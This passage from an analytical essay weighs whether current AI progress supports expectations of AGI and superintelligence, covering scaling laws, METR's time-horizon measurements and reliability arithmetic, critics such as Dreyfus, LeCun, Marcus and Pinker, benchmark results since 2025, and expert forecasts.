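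Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results and works best where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits it with the gains in coding and mathematics. The formula above doesn't cover that kind of training, but OpenAI still treats prediction as informative. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, the company has published how its models' perplexity, a measure that falls as loss falls, has improved over time, and has proposed using perplexity to pace AI development.

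### Kurzweil's succession of S-curves

Scaling laws describe one method, and any one method may stop producing gains. Kurzweil answers with his law of accelerating returns, in which each S-curve that levels off is followed by a steeper one. According to Fisher and Severini, he expects this "cascade of S-curves" to add up to exponential growth. If language models reached a plateau, Kurzweil could argue that some successor would continue the trend.

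This account is hard to test because any slowdown could be the pause before the next curve. Kurzweil replied to Modis that they disagreed only about how long the curves take to level off. Data could in principle settle a dispute about timing, but the data would have to cover technologies that nobody has invented yet.

Kurzweil's argument also supports a different conclusion from the one many optimists want. If a successor to language models reaches AGI, we can't use progress in language models to predict when AGI will arrive. Present AI would be a stepping stone only in the loose sense that it came earlier and helped people build its successor.

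Researchers also have to find the new curves. Fisher and Severini cite a 2020 economics paper that estimates research productivity halves about every 13 years. At that rate, the world would need to double its research effort every 13 years to keep progress steady. Optimists answer that AI, unlike earlier technologies, can do some of the research itself.

### AI that speeds AI research

Altman says progress would obviously be very different if AI let people do "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides some evidence of a speed-up. It estimates how often the company's agents complete internal research tasks on their own. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved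 monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

Some of the rise may not reflect better models. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026). People still supply most of the ideas. The researchers who worked on pretraining GPT-6 Astra credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last much longer.

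METR found that Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR identified AI as the main cause by elimination. Anthropic's test scores began to rise about twice as steeply around October 2025. METR ruled out extra computing power as the explanation, and it concluded that new staff, new data or a single breakthrough might have started the change but couldn't have sustained it for so long. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

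Even a real doubling of speed would lead to a runaway process only if each improvement in AI sped up research by more than enough to offset the greater difficulty of the next improvement. Otherwise the gains shrink from one round to the next. The figures from OpenAI and Anthropic show that AI now helps, but they don't show whether it helps either company enough to meet this condition.

### METR's time horizon

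The best-known evidence that mistakes are shrinking is METR's time horizon, which Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR records how long skilled professionals take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs an AI agent on each task about six times and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the human times at which the curve crosses those success rates, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.

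The horizon has grown enormously. The first five figures below come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The last comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which attributes it to The Information.

| Model | Released or measured | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes |
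| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

The horizon's doubling time depends on where one starts counting. The seven-month figure comes from Kwa and colleagues and covers the years since 2019. For the period since 2024, METR (2026) estimated 89 days after enlarging its task set in January. Faisal gives 3.6 months for the November update, and four months is a common round figure. Over three years, a horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 35-fold, while one that doubles every four months grows 512-fold.

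The longest horizons are also the least certain. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. METR needs many tasks that a model fails to estimate the task length at which it fails half the time, and few remained that the best models failed. The January set contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. For Claude Opus 4.6, Lee reports a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks, so its figures aren't strictly comparable with the older ones.

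Optimists who expect the trend to continue often cite Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip kept doubling. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* draws the comparison and notes that Moore's law lasted for more than 50 years. It also reports that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope of keeping METR's curve rising. Spending can sustain a trend, so this is a reason to expect it to last a while. But the trend might end because, under the scaling law, each further step costs several times more than the last.

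### A worked example

A 50% success rate is far too low for most work, so it is worth asking how far the trend must run before AI becomes dependable. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to calculate this. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. A long task is then a chain of small steps, and failing any one of them fails the whole. Success decays with length as a radioactive substance decays with time, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life:

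S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t, and T50 is the 50% horizon. The horizon at any other success rate p follows from this:

Tp = T50 × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

What follows is illustrative arithmetic, not a forecast. Take a 50% horizon of 16 hours, or 960 minutes.

- The 80% horizon is 960 × 0.322, which is about 309 minutes, or a little over 5 hours.
- The 99% horizon is about 14 minutes.
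- The 99.9% horizon is about 1.4 minutes.

So an agent that completes half of all two-day tasks could be trusted to succeed 99.9% of the time only on tasks that take a person less than a minute and a half. To reach that reliability on 8-hour tasks, its horizon would have to grow about 346-fold, or 8.4 doublings. That would take 2.8 years if the horizon doubles every four months and 4.9 years if it doubles every seven. An agent that already completes half of all 40-hour tasks would need only 1.3 fewer doublings.

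The calculation assumes that horizons at every success rate grow at the same pace. The 50% and 80% horizons did in the original data, doubling every 212 and 213 days, and METR expects a similar trend at higher success rates. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result.

### Which assumption fails?

If the failure rate were constant, a model like Claude Mythos Preview would have an 80% horizon of about 5 hours. METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes, so the model is less dependable on shorter tasks than its 50% horizon suggests.

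Ord's simple model assumes that the chance of failure stays constant throughout a task, and that tasks that take people equally long are equally hard for an AI. Either assumption could be wrong, and Ord at first thought the first was more likely to be. Hamilton (2026) had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a number, κ, for how the failure rate changes over time. If κ is below 1, an agent that has survived the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and withdrew his claim of a constant rate.

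That conclusion now looks premature. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of METR's type can arise even when every task has a constant failure rate, as long as the rate differs between tasks. As hard tasks drop out, the easy ones remain, so the average failure rate falls with length even though no single task gets safer. The proof requires the 80% horizon to be at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. For Mythos Preview the ratio is about a fifth, so the curve can't show whether the risk of failure rises, falls or stays the same during a task.

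Zhao suggests comparing repeated runs instead. If the failure rate is constant within each task, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds. In METR's older data, for five leading models, two runs both succeeded more often than one run of a task twice as long. Taken at face value, this means failure becomes more likely as a task goes on, the reverse of what Hamilton and Ord concluded. But it could also mean that the time a task takes humans only loosely tracks how hard it is for an AI, and in METR's newer data the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao thinks experiments that vary the length of the same task are needed to settle the question.

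The assumption of equal difficulty, at least, is false. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours (close to its 50% horizon), GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each task had been a coin toss, six runs of a task would have all succeeded or all failed only about 3% of the time.

Measurement error might also explain much of the gap. METR (2026) estimated in March that uncertainty about how long tasks take humans may inflate the best models' 50% horizons, and that correcting for it might lower them by about 30%. It also estimated that 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% higher. With both corrections, Mythos Preview's horizons would be 11.2 hours and 3 hours 43 minutes, and their ratio would be almost exactly what a constant failure rate predicts. However, METR made these estimates before it published a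 figure for Mythos Preview, and it couldn't rule out that either correction should be zero.

The choice of curve makes a large difference at high reliability. The second and third rows below, which are again illustrative arithmetic, use curves that pass through both of METR's figures for Mythos Preview.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99.9% horizon | Doublings to reach 8 hours at 99.9% | Years at 4 months each | Years at 7 months each |
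|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 5 h 9 min | 1.4 minutes | 8.4 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| METR's (log-logistic) | 3 h 6 min | 16 seconds | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| Weibull, κ = 0.69 | 3 h 6 min | 4 seconds | 12.7 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

Hamilton found that the Weibull and METR's own curve fit the data about equally well, and Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". The table still gives optimists some support, because even in its worst row, dependable eight-hour work arrives only a few years later. Exponential growth soon makes up for a low starting point.

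But the growth has to continue far beyond today's level. After 8.4 doublings, the 50% horizon would be about 5,500 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work, and after 12.7 it would be around fifty years. Nobody has tested an AI on a task anywhere near that long, or knows whether a fifty-year task for one person even makes sense.

### How dependable does AGI have to be?

AGI as defined here only has to match people, and people fail too. In the data that Ord examined, human professionals succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, and at a little over 20% of those that took 12 hours. By that standard, the best models have already overtaken them on METR's tasks. The comparison somewhat overstates the models' advantage, because METR's professionals lacked the background knowledge they would have in their own jobs. Still, particular kinds of work require no more than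 one failure in a thousand, but general intelligence does not. That level of reliability matters more for whether anyone will let AI work unsupervised. Even *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please!, doubted that the Mythos Preview result alone would persuade companies to hand over control.

Optimists also have a good reply that unreliable parts can make a reliable whole if the results can be checked. If an agent succeeds half the time and a computer can recognise a correct answer, ten independent attempts will produce at least one success 99.9% of the time. AI can help with mathematical proofs in roughly this way. For such tasks, nobody has to wait several years for the 99.9% horizon to catch up with the 50% horizon.

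The attempts have to be independent, though, and METR's figures for GPT-5 show that they often aren't. Trying again would have helped only on the third of tasks where GPT-5 sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. On the third where it always failed, ten attempts would probably all have failed. The method also requires an easy and trustworthy way to check the results.

### Abilities off the trend

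The time horizon measures progress in certain kinds of work, and it varies widely outside them. In its notes on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceive images poorly. METR also found that horizons in other fields grow exponentially, at rates similar to those in software. If so, a field with horizons 40 to 100 times shorter is only five to seven doublings behind, or roughly two to four years. This is the optimists' best answer to the objection that AI's abilities are uneven.

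The argument works only for abilities that follow a trend. Every task in METR's original set had an automatic score, none required the agent to deal with other agents, and few penalised a single mistake. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that results on such tasks are almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers, and Naam finds much shorter time horizons in the laboratories' own work. Kinniment and colleagues therefore included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers to score, and according to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

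Given these results, judgement could be like computer use by sight, a few years behind and improving at the same pace. Or it could depend on something that present training doesn't supply, since reinforcement learning is hard to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Finding out which would take several rounds of testing with successive models, because a single round of poor scores is consistent with both.

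## Does the record of AI progress support that argument?

Most critics of the argument accept that AI systems have improved but doubt that the improvement leads to AGI. Usually this is because they think language models lack some necessary part, or because they don't think intelligence is a single quantity that can keep rising. Some of these objections would hold even if test scores were very good, so it helps to consider them before looking at the scores.

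### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began criticising AI research in the 1960s, when programs could play draughts, prove simple theorems and translate short passages. Researchers treated each program as a first step towards human intelligence. Dreyfus replied that by the same reasoning, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he credited the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with naming this the first-step fallacy, and applied it to people waiting for the singularity. Early success predicts final success only if no serious obstacle lies in between, and people who have taken only the first steps may not be able to see one.

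A man climbing a tree gets closer to the moon with every metre, and a graph of his height would rise steadily until he reached the top. Measuring his climb more accurately wouldn't show whether climbing trees can get him to the moon. If AI is in the same position, better benchmarks won't show whether today's methods can lead to superintelligence.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, updated the objection in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She lists four fallacies, the first being that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. People had described the chess program Deep Blue, IBM's quiz program Watson and then GPT-3 as steps towards general AI, but each time common sense remained an obstacle. Another fallacy is Alexandr Wang's assumption that tasks that are hard for people must be hard for machines. Mitchell doesn't claim that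 AGI is impossible. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) she argues that AI doesn't "think" or "reason" as people do, and that researchers need better ways to measure what it does.

Dreyfus was right about the programs he criticised. They relied on hand-written rules, and the field got much further only after it changed its methods. Both sides can find some support in that history, because the old approach reached its limits but researchers found another.

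### Missing parts

Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposed a system that learns to predict what will happen in the world, largely by watching it, and plans by imagining the results of its actions. He thinks language models lack these abilities and can't get them from learning to continue a text. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026) quotes him as still calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

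In lectures since 2023, LeCun has supported this view with a short calculation. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, and that nothing brings it back. The chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is then:

P = (1 − e)^n

If one token in a thousand is wrong, a 1,000-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 attempts. But a model that notices and fixes 99% of its errors has an effective error rate of one in 100,000, and about 90% of its 10,000-token answers are correct. Newer models write long drafts before answering and do catch some of their own mistakes. Language models could therefore still succeed under LeCun's formula, but that depends on how well they can correct themselves, especially where no computer program can point out the error.

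A related worry is that error rates might keep falling but never fall far enough. Ephektikoi (2026), in *Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence*, a pseudonymous essay written with AI assistance, argues that error rates would also fall if they were approaching a floor above zero. Ephektikoi accepts that such a floor would be no obstacle if it were no higher than a good professional's error rate, but nobody has measured where any such floor lies.

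In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), Gary Marcus argued instead that neural networks, which pick up statistical patterns, need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules, like those of algebra or ordinary computer programs. He suspected that making the networks bigger was already bringing diminishing returns.

### One quantity or many

Steven Pinker objects to the idea that intelligence can be extrapolated. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) turned down a public debate with Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who thinks AI may well cause human extinction. Pinker criticised people who treat intelligence as a quantity of power that increases from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire on the exchange, summarises Pinker's view as intelligence being a mechanism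 and not an elixir. Pinker argued that any intelligent system is "good at solving some problems but not others" and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

*Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, from the blog Notes from the Circus, makes the same complaint about optimists. Altman has written that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a clever high school student, and expected AGI by 2027 if the trend continued in a straight line. Altman's formula makes sense only if equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of intelligence. Aschenbrenner's comparison assumes that school grades measure positions on a single scale, but they may only be stages that children happen to pass through in order.

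The difficulty remains even if intelligence is defined by results. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel recalls defining it as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, then realising that this would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Power depends heavily on trust and authority, which training a model to write code doesn't provide.

Pinker's point about experiment also suggests that a very clever system could still have to wait for experimental results. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) points out that, in the project to build the atomic bomb, Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, accounted for 4% of the cost, while the plants that made uranium and plutonium took 80%. This shows that brilliant physicists weren't enough, but Los Alamos's share of the cost doesn't measure how much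 they mattered, since nobody would have built the plants without them. The columnist adds that AI has done best in coding, mathematics and weather forecasting, which offer plenty of data, fast feedback and clear right answers. Work on curing cancer gets much slower and messier feedback.

### From "if" to "when"

In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist and author Cal Newport complains that many people stopped arguing that superintelligence will arrive and began to assume it. He imagines a speaker at a bioethics conference who spends an hour on how to fence in a cloned Tyrannosaurus, when the audience would want to know why the speaker thinks anyone can clone one. Newport says that people who had spent years asking what would happen if superintelligence arrived began, after ChatGPT, to ask what would happen when it did. If pressed, he says, they answer that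 a slightly smarter AI will build a smarter one, but they don't explain how anyone would build the first.

Newport has Eliezer Yudkowsky in mind, but the complaint applies at least as well to optimists. Zuckerberg, for example, went from describing self-improvement as slow to calling superintelligence "in sight" within three sentences. The complaint applies less well to Altman because he describes a mechanism, though he doesn't show that it will be strong enough.

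One of Newport's supporting claims, that the best coding models struggled to produce anything beyond basic demonstrations, is now out of date. Anthropic says that Claude writes over 80% of the code its engineers merge, though writing code under human direction is still far from designing a new AI system alone. A commenter who works on superintelligence safety, and who also doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence, replied to Newport that several experts who share this doubt, including LeCun, still consider superintelligence plausible within twenty years. If so, the failure of language models would only delay superintelligence.

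### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander answered Pinker with an open letter of his own in the autumn of 2026. His main argument, which doesn't depend on a theory of intelligence, is that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the series will surpass humans. He grants that progress will level off eventually but sees no reason why it should do so just below the human level.

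He then reviews earlier predictions, dating Pinker's doubts to 2019, around the time of GPT-2. Three years later both men took part in a long exchange about whether larger language models would eventually do all human intellectual work. Aaronson (2022), in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, recalls that Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Marcus had found that GPT-3 couldn't say how many trophies are on a table after somebody puts down two and adds another. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and GPT-4 no longer made them. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that chatbots couldn't work out that a person alive in the morning and in the evening was alive in the afternoon, and doubted that AI would "improve exponentially".

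Alexander clearly won these exchanges. Pinker has since admitted that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese summary of his letter. But the mistakes may not have gone away for the reason Alexander gave. Developers made the models larger, but they also trained them to reason step by step and let them run programs. Marcus has argued since 2025 that a language model that writes and runs code is the kind of hybrid he had been asking for. If he is right, some of the improvement credited to scaling came from adding a component the models had lacked.

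Alexander also disputes the claim that intelligence isn't one quantity. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that psychologists call g and that Pinker himself has written about. Alexander cites similar results for rats, primates and birds. For AI, he relies on *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), which compares many language models on standard tests. By his account, a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in their scores.

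A simplified case helps to show what that figure means. Suppose there are k tests and every pair of them has the same correlation r across models. The share of the total variation that the first factor explains is then:

share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If a single factor explains 80% of the variation across eight tests, the correlation between any two is about 0.77. A correlation that strong is hard to reconcile with the view that skill at one task predicts little about skill at another. Alexander slightly overstates the result when he says that the factor explains 80% of the variation on any benchmark, because the figure is an average across the tests and the factor could explain much less of the variation on a particular one.

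The finding doesn't show what the common factor is. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed a century ago that a general factor can appear even if each test draws on many small, unrelated abilities, so long as the tests share enough of them. In AI the explanation could be simpler, since a company that spends more on a model usually improves it at everything the company cares about. The scores also come from tests that researchers chose. If every model scored zero on a task, the scores wouldn't vary, so the factor couldn't measure an ability that all the models lacked.

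Alexander's argument doesn't require intelligence to be a quantity. He cites *On the Impossibility of Super-sized Machines* (Garfinkel et al., 2017), a joke paper arguing that no machine can be bigger than a person because size has many dimensions. A cruise ship is bigger than a person by any measure that matters. Similarly, a machine that beat people at every intellectual task would be superintelligent even if no one could measure its intelligence. This convincingly answers Pinker's objection to the word, but it doesn't tell us whether anyone can build such a machine. Alexander expects AI that keeps improving to overtake people eventually, even at the things it does worst. That doesn't necessarily follow, because an ability can improve forever and stay below a limit, just as the series 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on keeps rising but never reaches 1.

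### The scores since 2025

ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to a direct test of LeCun's objection. The ARC Prize Foundation built it from unfamiliar game-like environments that come without instructions. A system has to explore, work out the goal, form a model of how the environment behaves and plan its moves. People can solve all of the environments. According to the foundation, the best of the leading models scored 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

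Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day, and OpenAI says that it "saturates" the test. The score was higher because the harness, the software that surrounds a model and manages its memory, used context-management features that OpenAI had designed. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other models and doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. Developers may also have trained their models on similar games once they knew what the test involved. Even so, the rise weakens any claim that language models can't explore or plan at all in unfamiliar surroundings. LeCun could answer that a grid game is far simpler than a kitchen.

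FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and replaced the original 50 Tier 4 problems with a corrected set of 43. Correcting faulty problems could explain some of the rise, but not most of it.

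Epoch also combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. It assumes that each model has a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and that the expected score follows from the gap between them:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, and α sets how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Epoch reports that the highest-scoring models had 142.3 points at the end of 2024 and 167 in September 2026, with growth of about 14 points a year since September 2024. Alexander cites the index as a sort of IQ for AI. But Epoch assumes that each model has a single level of capability, so a rising index can't be evidence against Pinker on that point. If the formula predicted the scores on some benchmarks badly, that would be evidence for his view.

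| Measure | Earlier result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, like-for-like harness | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025, original problems) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, corrected problems) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 125.8 (GPT-4, March 2023) | 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The most striking mathematical results have not all been checked equally well. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) describes how Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model supplied the main idea, and leading mathematicians then verified it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is less settled. In the days after the announcement, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* called the proof unverified,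 but Williams says that others have since verified it. Zvi reports that Anthropic has cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the hypothesis as mathematicians understand it. The Navier–Stokes result is best described as OpenAI's claim, although Alexander and the Korea Times both treat it as fact. The million-dollar prizes for these two problems require publication and a two-year wait for mathematicians to accept a proof, so neither result could have won one yet.

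### Work that nobody can mark automatically

AI does much worse when success depends on expert judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering on their own, but the researchers who wrote the original papers judged the results and rejected both. A run on one of the questions with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results.

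Two papers are a very small sample, and judges who have already answered a question themselves may be hard to please. NeurIPS also rejects about three quarters of submissions, so a rejection doesn't mean an agent is worse than a typical researcher. The study is useful because it separates two abilities that benchmarks usually combine. The agents could carry out experiments, but they didn't turn them into research that experts accepted.

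The evidence from inside OpenAI is mixed. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Naam read the success rates on the company's real research tasks as flat, while benchmark scores were rising quickly. OpenAI's own figures for October suggest that success rates improved, but both readings are uncertain because the tasks that researchers hand over may have changed. Even in the October figures, agents failed more than half the time at work that takes a person an afternoon.

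A single success rate also doesn't show how a system fails. If an agent fails at the same tasks every time, as GPT-5 did with some of METR's, users can learn what to trust it with, which they can't do with an agent that has the same score but fails at random. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (February 2026), Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues therefore measured reliability separately from accuracy. They examined whether agents gave the same results on repeated runs, coped with small changes such as reworded instructions, could tell when they were likely to be wrong, and limited the damage from their errors. Across 14 models and two benchmarks, they found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

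Those models are older than Astra, and a repeat of the study might find more improvement. Still, the result counts against the assumption that reliability improves automatically with ability. If it doesn't, developers will have to work on reliability directly, which may be an ordinary engineering problem rather than a sign that the models lack a necessary part.

Nautilus reports that some newer language models did worse than older ones on a test by Hector Zenil of King's College London and colleagues. The test measured how well models extract the pattern behind a set of data and use it to predict what comes next. Zenil defines superintelligence as flawless performance at this, a standard that no person meets. Even so, the result conflicts with Alexander's remark that GPT-6 is better than GPT-2 "in every way", or at least makes it unsafe to generalise the remark to every new model.

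Eryk Salvaggio doubts that passing tests could ever be enough to show that AGI has arrived. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, a reply to a *Nature* commentary arguing that it already had, Salvaggio (2026) calls it circular to evaluate a system with the same tests used to build it. That is a fair warning about benchmarks that developers aim at, but it has little force against the Erdős problem, because nobody could have trained a model on a solution that didn't exist. And if the question is whether AI can do most human cognitive work, it doesn't matter whether its internal process counts as thought.

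### Forecasts and outcomes

Forecasters have often been too cautious about benchmarks. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned predictions of how AI would do a year later on MATH, a set of competition problems. As he reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022), the forecasters expected a top score of about 13%, but the actual score was about 50%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In a larger tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022, AI experts had given an average chance of 8.6% that this would happen by 2025, and superforecasters, people with an excellent record at prediction, had given 2.3%.

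Predictions about what AI would do in the world have tended to err the other way, by expecting too much too soon. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years, yet hospitals still employ them. A forecast of AGI contains both kinds of prediction, so we can't tell from the record which way to correct it.

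Forecasts of AGI also vary by decades depending on the definition. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When they were asked about machines fully automating every occupation, the date was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same ability, which suggests that many of the answers were not firm beliefs.

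More recent forecasts differ just as much. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming it arrives this century. Its definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In July, forecasters on the website Metaculus, who use looser definitions, gave August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for a general one. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But AI can't meet a definition that covers every occupation until it has the last ability required, and benchmarks mostly measure the abilities that develop first.

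Some forecasts will be easier to check soon. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, makes fun of "AI 2027", a scenario that Alexander co-wrote, because the year it named as most likely was then six weeks away. He notes that the authors' median dates were somewhat later. The extermination he quotes from the scenario takes place in mid-2030, so the end of 2027 will test only the authors' expectations about how quickly AI develops.

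### What continued gains leave open

The results since 2025 are good evidence that AI is still improving and has gained several abilities that critics said it lacked. Counting trophies, exploring an unfamiliar game and proving new theorems were each beyond language models at some point in the past seven years. If people keep naming missing abilities and AI keeps acquiring them, it is reasonable to expect AI to acquire the next one too. The case of Dreyfus's climber is different, because nobody had named a series of obstacles between the tree and the moon and then watched him pass them.

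However, this reasoning can't rule out that something is missing. Critics tend to choose gaps that can be tested, and developers can then train AI to do well on those tests. Abilities that are hard to score, such as learning a job gradually by doing it, are left out of that process. We can't infer from rising scores on other tasks whether AI will pick up these abilities anyway or needs the kind of learning that LeCun describes.

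The objection also needs a date and a test, or no amount of progress could count against it. Marcus supplied both in 2022, when he listed five things he thought AI wouldn't be able to do by 2029: follow the plot of a film, answer questions reliably about a novel, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, turn any mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check, and cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen. This autumn's formal proofs suggest that AI is close to doing the mathematical task. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, FrontierMath and Epoch's index provide little evidence about whether it can do the cooking.

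## Is it consistent to expect superintelligence and dismiss its dangers?

Suppose that AI does keep improving until it far exceeds people. Critics of techno-optimism have an argument for this case that needs no forecast of its own, because it starts from the optimists' forecast:

1. Future AI will be able to cure most diseases and remake the economy.
2. A system that can do those things can also do harm on a similar scale.
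3. So anyone who expects the cures and the wealth should take the chance of disaster just as seriously, or give a reason not to.

Marc Andreessen's 2023 essay, as quoted by Fudzilla, expected AI to help with challenges "from curing all diseases to achieving interstellar travel", and wanted every scientist, government leader and military commander to have an AI partner. It is hard to accept these examples and deny that such AI could also be dangerous. An assistant that makes a general better at winning wars would help whichever general has it. Interstellar travel would bring dangers too. Even at a tenth of the speed of light, a ship would take over forty years to reach the nearest star, and each kilogram of it would carry about 4.5 × 10^14 joules, roughly the energy of seven Hiroshima bombs, so people who could build it could destroy a city with a small piece of it.

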